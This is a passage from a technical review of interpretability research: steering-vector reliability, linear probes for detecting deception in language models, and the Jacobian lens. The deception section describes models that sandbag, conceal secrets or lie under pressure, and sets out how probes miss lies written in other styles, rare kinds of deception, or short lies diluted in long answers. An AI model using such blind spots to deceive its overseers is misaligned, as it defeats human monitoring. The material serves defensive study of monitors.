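In CAA, each question normally appears with a single wording of the contrast, so a researcher can't tell whether two difference vectors point in different directions because of the question or the wording. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, varied the two separately. They chose 20 concepts, including hedging, evil and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining every instruction pair with every question gave 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

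They define alignment as the average cosine between all pairs of these vectors, recorded at the last token before the answer begins:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \hat\Delta_i^\top \hat\Delta_j, \qquad N = 500$$

where $\hat\Delta_i$ is a difference rescaled to length 1. This splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{A} \approx 0.008\,\gamma + 0.992\,\lambda$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average cosine between differences from the same question with different instructions, and $\lambda$ is the average between differences from different questions. The weights are simply the shares of the two kinds of pair. Concept granularity is the ratio

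$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\gamma}{\mathcal{A}}$$

averaged over layers. If the instructions agree within a question at a cosine of 0.6, but questions agree with one another only at 0.3, $\mathcal{G}$ is about 2. The direction then turns from question to question, and the average is a compromise.

To measure how well models can be steered toward each concept, Robertson and colleagues searched over all layers and nine steering strengths, running three searches of 50 trials per concept. A judge model scored each set of answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and again for coherence, and the result was the mean of the two scores. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best results (correlation −0.46). They also needed more trials to get close to their best result.

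A correlation of −0.46 leaves roughly four fifths of the variation unexplained, and the 60 combinations use the same 20 concepts three times each. The granularity values were also modest, from 0.73 to 1.30. Granularity can fall below 1 because two differences from the same question always come from different instructions, while a fifth of the pairs from different questions share the same instructions. Inconsistent instructions therefore lower the score, so granularity doesn't measure the effect of the question alone.

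A separate breakdown of the variance gives more direct evidence that the concept's direction depends on the question. In activations averaged over the answers, the instructions accounted for 16% of the variation in direction, the questions for 42%, and specific combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Some of the question effect is due to chance, because each mean covers only five instruction pairs. But even if all the combination-specific variation were random, it would explain only about 10 of the questions' 42 percentage points.

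This still isn't evidence of opposed modes, because an averaged vector can steer every question the right way, only less efficiently, even if the direction differs by 60 degrees between questions. Robertson and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 questions, so their results don't show how many individual inputs got worse.

Their workflow, GRACE, uses these measurements to look for problems that a researcher can fix before steering. If a few very long differences dominate the mean, it rescales every difference to the same length. The largest gain from this was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 3 27B. If some instruction pairs are inconsistent with the rest, GRACE can leave them out. This raised the score for hallucination by 3.2 points in Gemma 2 2B but lowered it by 1.3 in matched tests on Gemma 3 27B. None of the fixes overcame high granularity. Reweighting the instructions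 hardly changed the vector, and steering along the main direction in which questions differed lowered the score by 18.8 points. For such concepts the authors recommend methods that adapt to the input, such as *IDEEA* (2026), which matches activations to clusters.

### How much does poor search explain?

Robertson and colleagues nevertheless argue that a useful single direction usually exists, and that many reported failures come from testing every concept at the same layer and strength. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer they found ranged from 5 to 45 across concepts, and the best strength from 1.0 to 4.5. Using one layer and strength for all of them would have made some concepts look impossible to steer.

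In Gemma 3 27B, the best steering vector scored higher than the average of the five written instructions for 10 of the 20 concepts, and fell short by less than 6 points for the other 10. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the search for the best vectors used the same questions as the evaluation. The smaller Gemma 2 2B did worse. Its best vector for "evil" scored only 55, while a coherent answer with no trace of the concept would score about 50.

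Alignment also speeds up the search. Ranking layers by $\mathcal{A}$ and searching only the top 15 reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 on average. Restricting the search noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations, by up to 10.8 points. GRACE reduced that number to 4 by adding layers that ranked highly on activations from the answers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives a simple example of a poor search for the layer at which to steer. On prompts whose answer was London, a vector for Paris redirected Gemma-2-2B's completions at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer, where researchers often steer. Billa chose the layer by applying the model's output matrix to intermediate activations and checking whether the right answer came out. For the factual concepts tested, the right answer never came out in layers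 0 to 15 of 26, although a nonlinear probe could already find it there. For other concepts, such as whether a number is odd or even, steering barely worked at any layer, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

A poor choice of layer or strength also seems unlikely to explain most of the anti-steerable inputs in the multiple-choice studies. Tan and colleagues tested every layer on separate validation data, and the best one was nearly the same for most datasets. More importantly, some inputs moved the wrong way while others from the same dataset moved the right way at the same layer and strength. A different setting would have to correct the failures without creating new ones.

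Raising the steering strength doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly moved at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Even a wide search over steering settings can fail to find one that works. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and a related method on up to 36 models. They tried every layer and, for function vectors, strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 attention heads. Several model families showed no improvement or got worse. The result doesn't carry over directly to CAA, because these methods transfer a task from examples instead of contrasting two answers. But function vectors, like CAA vectors, are averages over prompts.

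### A small but sensitive part of the vector

Another possible explanation is that a small part of the steering vector lies along directions in which the model's output changes abruptly. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of the output with respect to the steering vector, which is how quickly the output's sensitivity to the vector changes as the vector varies. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it identified the 15 directions with the strongest curvature. The CAA vector's component along these directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of its squared length. When that component was used alone for steering, the unwanted token scored higher than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing it from the full vector improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

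If later layers respond erratically along these directions, an input could move the wrong way even when the concept has the same direction everywhere. But removing the sensitive part hardly changed next-token probabilities, and Tan's and Braun's multiple-choice tests depend on those probabilities. Erratic responses may therefore be a better explanation of why long outputs deteriorate than of why some inputs in those tests are anti-steerable.

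On three of the four tasks, the full CAA vector also had the wrong sign at most layers. This makes the choice of layer more important, but the wrong signs could reflect a confound, since each vector came from only 20 pairs and the test counted specific words, such as "Great" for positive sentiment.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The causes make different predictions about which inputs fail when the researcher changes one thing at a time. A suitable dataset would contain every question in both letter orders, and the researcher would measure the slope separately for each input:

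| Change | Opposed modes | Confound with the answer letter | Poor search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a better layer and strength for the whole dataset | The same inputs fail | The same inputs fail | Most failures disappear |
| Swap the letters but keep the question | The same questions fail | Other questions fail | Little changes |
| Build a vector from similar inputs, with letters balanced | It works on that group and fails on the other | Little changes | Little changes |

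The researcher should choose the layer and strength on one half of the questions and count failures on the other half. Otherwise a wide search will find a setting that happens to suit the test questions. Swapping the answer letters then shows which of the remaining failures depend on the format. The same test works for other suspected confounds, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the options.

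For the rest, the researcher would group questions by their difference vectors, build one vector per group, and test each vector on new questions from every group. If there are two opposed modes, each vector should work on its own group and reverse the behaviour on the other. The researcher would also need to test vectors built from random groups of the same size, because a vector built from fewer questions is noisier and will fail more often anyway. If no vector works on some inputs, the concept may have no usable direction for those inputs, as with odd and even numbers in Billa's tests.

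None of these studies combines all three steps. Tan and colleagues compared answer letters but fixed the layer for each model, while Robertson and colleagues searched thoroughly but averaged over questions. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras, a vector that had favoured "Yes" began to favour "No" without any change in the answer letters, but they didn't repeat the test across layers and strengths.

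Changing the layer can also remove opposed modes. For example, Marks and Tegmark's truth directions for plain and negated statements were opposite only in the early layers of the smaller LLaMA-2 model. A researcher who steered that model at an early layer would see reversals that steering at a later layer would fix, even though the modes at the early layer really were opposed. The researcher can detect this by comparing the groups' difference vectors at both layers.

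## Do averaged probes miss unusual or rare kinds of deception?

Probes trained on one way of making a model lie miss other kinds of deception, and on some tests they rate true statements as more deceptive than lies. These misses are hard to notice because the probe returns a low score, just as it would for an honest answer, whereas a steering vector's failure usually shows in the model's output. It is less clear whether probes miss lies because models represent different kinds of deception differently or because the training examples were too alike.

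### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, introduced the probe that most later studies use as a baseline. Bajwa and Poesio's deception prompts, described earlier, copy its design. The probe is a logistic regression trained on activations from truncated true statements to tell whether the preceding instruction was honest or deceptive. To score a new response, the researchers average the probe's scores across the response's tokens.

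The probe was tested on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

That second result probably overstates how well the probe works. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method, as described, averages the probe's scores over each response's tokens, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it. With the threshold set as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The AUC is unaffected because it doesn't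 depend on a threshold.

The probe also raises false alarms. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the probe responded to honest confessions of earlier deception. It responded far less to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text. The training pairs can't separate the two, because the only instruction that mentions deception also asks for it. Averaging caused some other errors, where the scores on individual tokens looked reasonable but their mean gave the wrong answer.

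### Two thousand probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, investigated which design choices matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
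|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers, but they tried 12 sets of training data, from simple comparisons to chains of inference, and the choice of set made little difference. Averaging over more facts therefore seems to give a more precise estimate of the same contrast, much as more questions did for each of Braun's prompt formats, while changing the contrast gives a different probe.

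Natarajan and colleagues then wrote an honest and a deceptive instruction for each of 16 types of human deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the deceptive one is to hide how the model knows things or leave out relevant context.

They tested the probes on ten sets of Gemma's own responses. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they know are false. The table compares the original instruction pair with whichever of the new pairs did best on each set:

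| Test set | Original pair | Best matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on separate examples and then used on every set, had a mean AUC of 0.721, only 0.032 above the baseline. Most of the possible improvement therefore came from using different probes for different sets.

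The original probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer, but a probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may give the truth a high deception score when the model's role calls for a lie.

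The compliance test described earlier, in which only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, supports this. In Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.170 for an instruction-pair probe. The probe may have learned to detect disobedience, which would also explain why it flags a spokesperson who tells the truth.

### Why 0.797 is an optimistic figure

Natarajan and colleagues picked the best matching probe for each set after seeing the results on that set, which favours probes that did well by chance. With about 200 responses, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.036. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest AUC would be about 0.06 too high. The real bias is probably smaller because the probes' scores are correlated.

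To check how much of the ranking was luck, the researchers split each test set in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the match between probe and test set is partly real. They don't report the chosen probes' AUCs on the second half, which would have given a fairer figure than 0.797.

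Someone monitoring a model doesn't know beforehand which kind of deception will occur, so they can't choose the matching probe. Running all 16 probes at once would catch more deception, but each would add its own false alarms.

To avoid choosing probes in hindsight, the researchers then created a new test set for each type of deception and used the probe written for that type. This probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Its AUC was at least 0.989 for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many other probes also did well on these sets. Choosing a probe for a known threat therefore seems useful, although the new test sets also used prompts that told the model to deceive, which makes them easier than most real cases.

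### The same lies in a different style

A probe can fail even when the kind of deception stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On the main data, where the models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.998.

Kumar then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. According to the Paper Notes summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the average AUC fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter model, which is about the level of guessing. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the AUC rose to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. The larger model evidently did represent the difference,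 but a probe trained on one style had relied on something else.

Varied training fixed the style problem, but Kumar didn't find one direction that worked for every kind of deception. Probes trained on one of factual lies, role-play or MASK transferred poorly to the other two. The choice of layer didn't explain this, because in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, retraining a probe at the layer that suited the new data slightly lowered its AUC, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained.

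Kumar also rejects a single direction because the direction along which activations vary most had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while combinations of five such directions exceeded 0.90. The poor transfer is better evidence that different kinds of deception have different directions. A linear classifier that combines five directions still scores activations along one direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes were single directions and scored nearly perfectly on the same data. The AUC result shows that deception isn't what varies most in the activations.

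Even the nearly perfect scores may not show that the probe detects lying. In 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but may have given the correct answer anyway. This made no difference to the AUC, so the probe apparently detected the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it.

### Several modes or narrow training data?

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may represent different kinds of deception along different directions, so that a probe trained on one kind misses the others. Or the model may have one direction that works for all of them, which the probe didn't learn because its training examples had too much else in common.

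Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on 80% of each test set and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive responses in almost any one set. This result fits both explanations, because the ten probes could point in ten different directions or all in nearly the same one. Some probes may also depend on quirks of a particular set, such as a difference in format between its honest and deceptive responses.

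The best evidence that narrow training data explains these failures comes from von Klinski's team. When both true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the AUC of the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe, trained on plain and negated statements of fact, had an AUC of 0.885 on this test but 0.105 on the compliance test. The team then trained a new probe on data that added one topic and the instruction-conflicting answers mentioned earlier, and its AUCs on the two tests were 0.976 and 1.000. This probe is a single direction, so the model doesn't seem to need a separate direction for each situation, at least for false statements about simple facts.

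Other results favour several modes. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of their 16 probes and found four groups. Scores from six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. A second group of six, including the probes for concealment and outright lies, had an average correlation of 0.53, and the probe for invented sources formed its own group. So there may be several modes, though fewer than the 16 human categories. But the groups could also arise because different instructions introduced different confounds.

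More varied training data doesn't always help, either. Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on the more varied data from Natarajan's team and tested it on lies elicited by 64 different prompts. Across their models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

They also trained 13 models to keep secrets. One kind assumes the user is female, writes this in its private reasoning, and denies it when asked. The original instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, but the threshold from ordinary chat no longer worked, as in the earlier example of two contexts with different baselines.

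To find out whether the extra training had caused the failure, Cooney and colleagues gave models without that training the same secret about gender in a prompt. The probe's accuracy was again close to chance, so the kind of deception seems to have been the problem for this probe. A different probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", worked well on the prompted secret and got worse only after the extra training.

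The two explanations are also less opposed than they seem. If two kinds of deception have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 at right angles, the vector $w = d_1 + d_2$ responds equally to both:

$$w^\top d_1 = w^\top d_2 = 1$$

One probe can therefore detect several modes if its training data include them and their directions don't conflict. A difference in means would weight each direction by how often it occurs, as in the earlier 95/5 example. Logistic regression can give the rare direction more weight if the common one alone leaves too many errors. Both explanations are true in this case, because deception has several modes and varied training data would fix the probe.

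For lies about simple facts, narrow training data now looks like the better explanation. The question is more open for sandbagging and concealment, where a response can mislead without stating anything false. One could test this directly by training one linear probe on all ten of Natarajan's sets, and training another on nine and testing it on the tenth. If the first worked and the second failed, the missing kind of training data would be the problem. If even the first failed, the sets would probably need different directions. Natarajan and colleagues reported neither result.

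### A good score with a blind spot

As in the earlier 95/5 example, a test that combines many kinds of deception can hide a failure on one of them. If kind $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the deceptive responses, and every kind is compared with the same honest responses, the overall AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_k \pi_k\, \text{AUC}_k$$

This follows from the definition, because a random deceptive response belongs to kind $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Suppose 95% of the deceptive responses are of a kind on which the probe has an AUC of 0.99, and 5% are of a kind on which it has an AUC of 0.40. Then

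$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605$$

The probe does worse than guessing on the rare kind of deception, even though its overall AUC of 0.96 looks excellent. If it ranked all of those rare deceptive responses below every honest one, the overall AUC would still be 0.94.

Detection rates have the same problem. If the rare kind makes up 5% of cases, a probe that catches 95% of the common kind and none of the rare kind still catches about 90% overall. If a model could learn which lies go undetected, the rare kind might become more common.

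Reporting a separate AUC for each kind of deception can show whether a probe misses a rare kind, and it doesn't take many examples. With 10 deceptive responses of the rare kind and 200 honest ones, an AUC of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.09, small enough to distinguish it from 0.99. But someone first has to recognise that those 10 responses are deceptive and belong to a separate kind.

Deception may also be rare among all responses, which the AUC doesn't reflect. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 73% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 137 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

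### A short lie in a long answer

Averaging over tokens can hide a short lie, just as it shrinks a one-token event in a turn-averaged SAE. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers pairs of texts that are identical up to the last token. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations before that token are identical too and cancel in the subtraction. If the texts have $L$ tokens, the difference between their averages is

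$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(h_t^+ - h_t^-\big) = \frac{h_L^+ - h_L^-}{L}$$

This is the difference at the last token, divided by the length of the text. The film reviews in the study had a median length of about 195 tokens, against 17 to 20 for short factual statements, so a review contributed a difference about a tenth as large. Reading only the last token raised the AUC of difference-in-means probes by 0.022 but did not change the AUC of logistic regression probes.

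The effect on a probe's score can be much larger. Suppose each token's score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and ten deceptive tokens score 5 points higher. In a response of $n$ tokens, the lie raises the mean score by $50/n$, and the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The lie therefore raises the mean by $50/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 7.1 for 50 tokens, 2.2 for 500 and 0.7 for 5,000.

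If the probe instead averages over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, the lie stands out by about 16 standard deviations, however long the response is. A longer response has more runs that could score high by chance, but even with 5,000 runs, the highest chance score would typically be less than 4 standard deviations above zero. Real token scores are less regular than this, so false alarms are a greater problem in practice.

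The largest test of this comes from Google DeepMind, though it concerns requests for help with cyberattacks and not deception. The researchers behind *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained most of their probes on short prompts, then hid harmful requests among large amounts of software code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
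|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token for each part of the probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The plain mean missed almost every attack in a long prompt. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack but also flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, at least in this version. Short windows avoided both problems without training on long prompts, which multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

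The plain mean can still be the best choice when the evidence is spread over the whole response. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression, tested on deception data unlike its training data, had an AUC of 0.722 with the mean over tokens and 0.571 with only the last token. The last token was better for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. Those replies all followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging mixed one informative token with many uninformative ones.

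Taking the highest-scoring token isn't a safe default for short texts either. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment on the last token, then compared ways of scoring new text. Using the highest score over all tokens was worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC. This is probably partly because they didn't fit the directions on the other tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found that the best method varied with the topic in text about companies' environmental and social records.

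None of the deception studies varies the length of a lie while keeping the rest of the response the same. The Gemini results suggest that a probe using the plain mean would miss a single false sentence in a long report. But a lie may also affect the activations of later tokens, which would make it easier to detect.

### Deception that nobody has labelled

These studies don't test probes on rare, unlabelled kinds of natural deception. In most of their data, researchers prompted the model to lie or gave it a role that calls for lying. The insider-trading and MASK scenarios are closer to natural deception, but researchers designed them to produce deception and knew what to look for. Cooney and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had no examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable model lying strategically about its goals.

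Labelling such a case is difficult. To show that a statement is a lie rather than a mistake, researchers have to show that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues note that this limits test sets to lies that at least one method can detect. They kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. A monitor that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on their secretive models, much better than any probe, but they warn that the selection favoured it. The test would have excluded a model that kept its belief out of its written reasoning.

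Tests for known confounds can't rule out unknown ones. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on the question "did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all three confound tests from von Klinski's team. Yet its AUC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Something else caused this failure, and the team didn't identify it.

To get closer to testing probes on unusual deception, researchers could exclude one kind of deception from the training data and from the data used to choose the layer, threshold and pooling method, then test the probe on that kind. This would show how well the probe generalises to a kind of deception that wasn't used to develop it. It still wouldn't give a detection rate for natural deception, because researchers would already know how to produce the excluded kind.

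## When does averaging reveal something a single prompt conceals?

Averaging works best when the effect a researcher wants to find is the same in every context and everything else varies. In a single prompt, that constant effect is mixed with the varying ones and may be much smaller than they are. The Jacobian lens averages how activations affect a model's output across contexts, and a method for examining fine-tuned models similarly averages how fine-tuning changes activations. Both can miss effects that reverse between contexts or occur in only a few of them.

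### From one Jacobian to an average

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. Suppose a researcher changes the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, by a small vector $\delta$. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final-layer residual stream at that position and possibly at later ones. At position $t'$, the alteration is approximately

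$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian, written $K_{t,t'}$. Multiplying $K_{t,t'}\delta$ by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives the approximate change in every token's score.

On one prompt, this matrix mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Strengthening the "France" direction might raise the score of "Paris", because the question asks for a capital. In a prompt about languages, it might raise "French" instead. What these contexts may have in common is that a stronger "France" direction makes the model more likely to say "France" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues isolate this disposition by averaging:

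$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[K_{t,t'}\big]$$

The average, written $\mathbb{E}$, runs over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to pretraining data. To read an activation, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens, most of them words or parts of words.

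Each token has a lens vector at each layer, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation, so a lens vector is a concept direction like the ones in earlier sections. However, it averages how changing the activation affects the output, whereas a difference in means uses average activations when the concept is present.

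The lens can pick up concepts that don't appear in the text the model is writing. In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top lens word was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" from earlier to later layers.

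### How the lens compares with its rivals

Two older methods also turn activations into words. The three differ in what they do to the activation before applying the output matrix:

| Method | Transformation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Mostly unreadable in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | A linear map fitted to match the model's final prediction | Tends to give the answer too early |
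| Jacobian lens | The average Jacobian | Poor at predicting the next token |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two. In one prompt, where the intermediate concept was Mars and the answer was "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gave meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model.

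On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept also changed the output roughly twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept.

The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review Anthropic requested, offers an explanation. A regression from activations to outputs picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers haven't computed yet. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

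The J-lens needs little averaging. With 10 prompts, it already outperformed both competing methods, and using 1,000 brought only modest further gains. The review calls even a one-prompt lens "pretty respectable", and its author used a 25-prompt lens on Qwen 3.6 27B to replicate experiments from the paper.

This doesn't show that averaging hardly matters, because the Jacobian for one prompt is already an average over pairs of a source position with itself or a later position. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 such pairs, so a one-prompt lens averages over many positions, although they all come from the same text.

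Pairs of source and target positions don't contribute equally to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each pair's Jacobian by adding up its squared entries. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, mainly those in which the target was at or just after the source, or those involving a few especially influential positions. When the researchers built the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions, it recovered intermediate concepts better. A plain mean gives large Jacobians more influence, so the average may reflect far fewer contexts than the number of prompts suggests.

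### Swapping soccer for rugby

To test whether lens vectors affect what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Suppose the model is about to say "Soccer". The researchers take the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" as the columns of a matrix $V$ and find the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two coordinates:

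$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, although it had been outside the top ten before.

They then repeated the test with ordinary concept vectors, made with the "Tell me about…" prompt. They split each vector into a part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Even the remainder's small effect seems to depend on the lens directions, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens vectors at their original values.

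The standard method averages activations, but most of the resulting vector has little to do with whether the model can name the concept. Averaging effects separates the small part that matters for naming from the rest.

Two details limit this conclusion. First, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length before the swap, although the remainder was originally nearly four times as long, so the test compares the parts' directions, not how much each contributes at its natural size. Second, the lens vectors come from effects on output words, which gives them an advantage in a test that scores output words.

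Swapping an intermediate concept is a harder test, because the answer has to change to a word other than the one swapped in. The review found these results more convincing. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better than swapping the answer. If the France and Paris vectors both just represented something like "Frenchness", the two swaps should work about equally well, as they did on some of the prompts the reviewer examined in Qwen.

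### The template lens

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for "blackmail", which Claude's tokenizer splits into pieces. To cover such words, Gurnee and colleagues went back to averaging activations. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, with varied topics and styles. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages for word $w$ to get $\mu_w$, and computed

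$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the covariance-corrected difference in means from earlier, with "about to say $w$" as the concept.

A result called Stein's lemma explains why this should resemble the J-lens, which averages gradients. In one dimension, let $x$ follow a normal distribution with density $\varphi$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the density is

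$$\varphi'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(x)$$

For any smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(x)] = \int g'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = -\int g(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]$$

An average slope therefore equals an average of values, weighted by their distance from the mean. For activations, the corresponding formula is

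$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(h)(h-\mu)\big]$$

Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the model says $w$ next. The left side is an average gradient, much like a J-lens vector. If $g$ is close to 1 on the passages for $w$ and close to 0 on the others, the right side is approximately $p_w\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$, where $p_w$ is the share of passages that are for $w$. This is the same as the template except for its length and the small constant $\lambda$.

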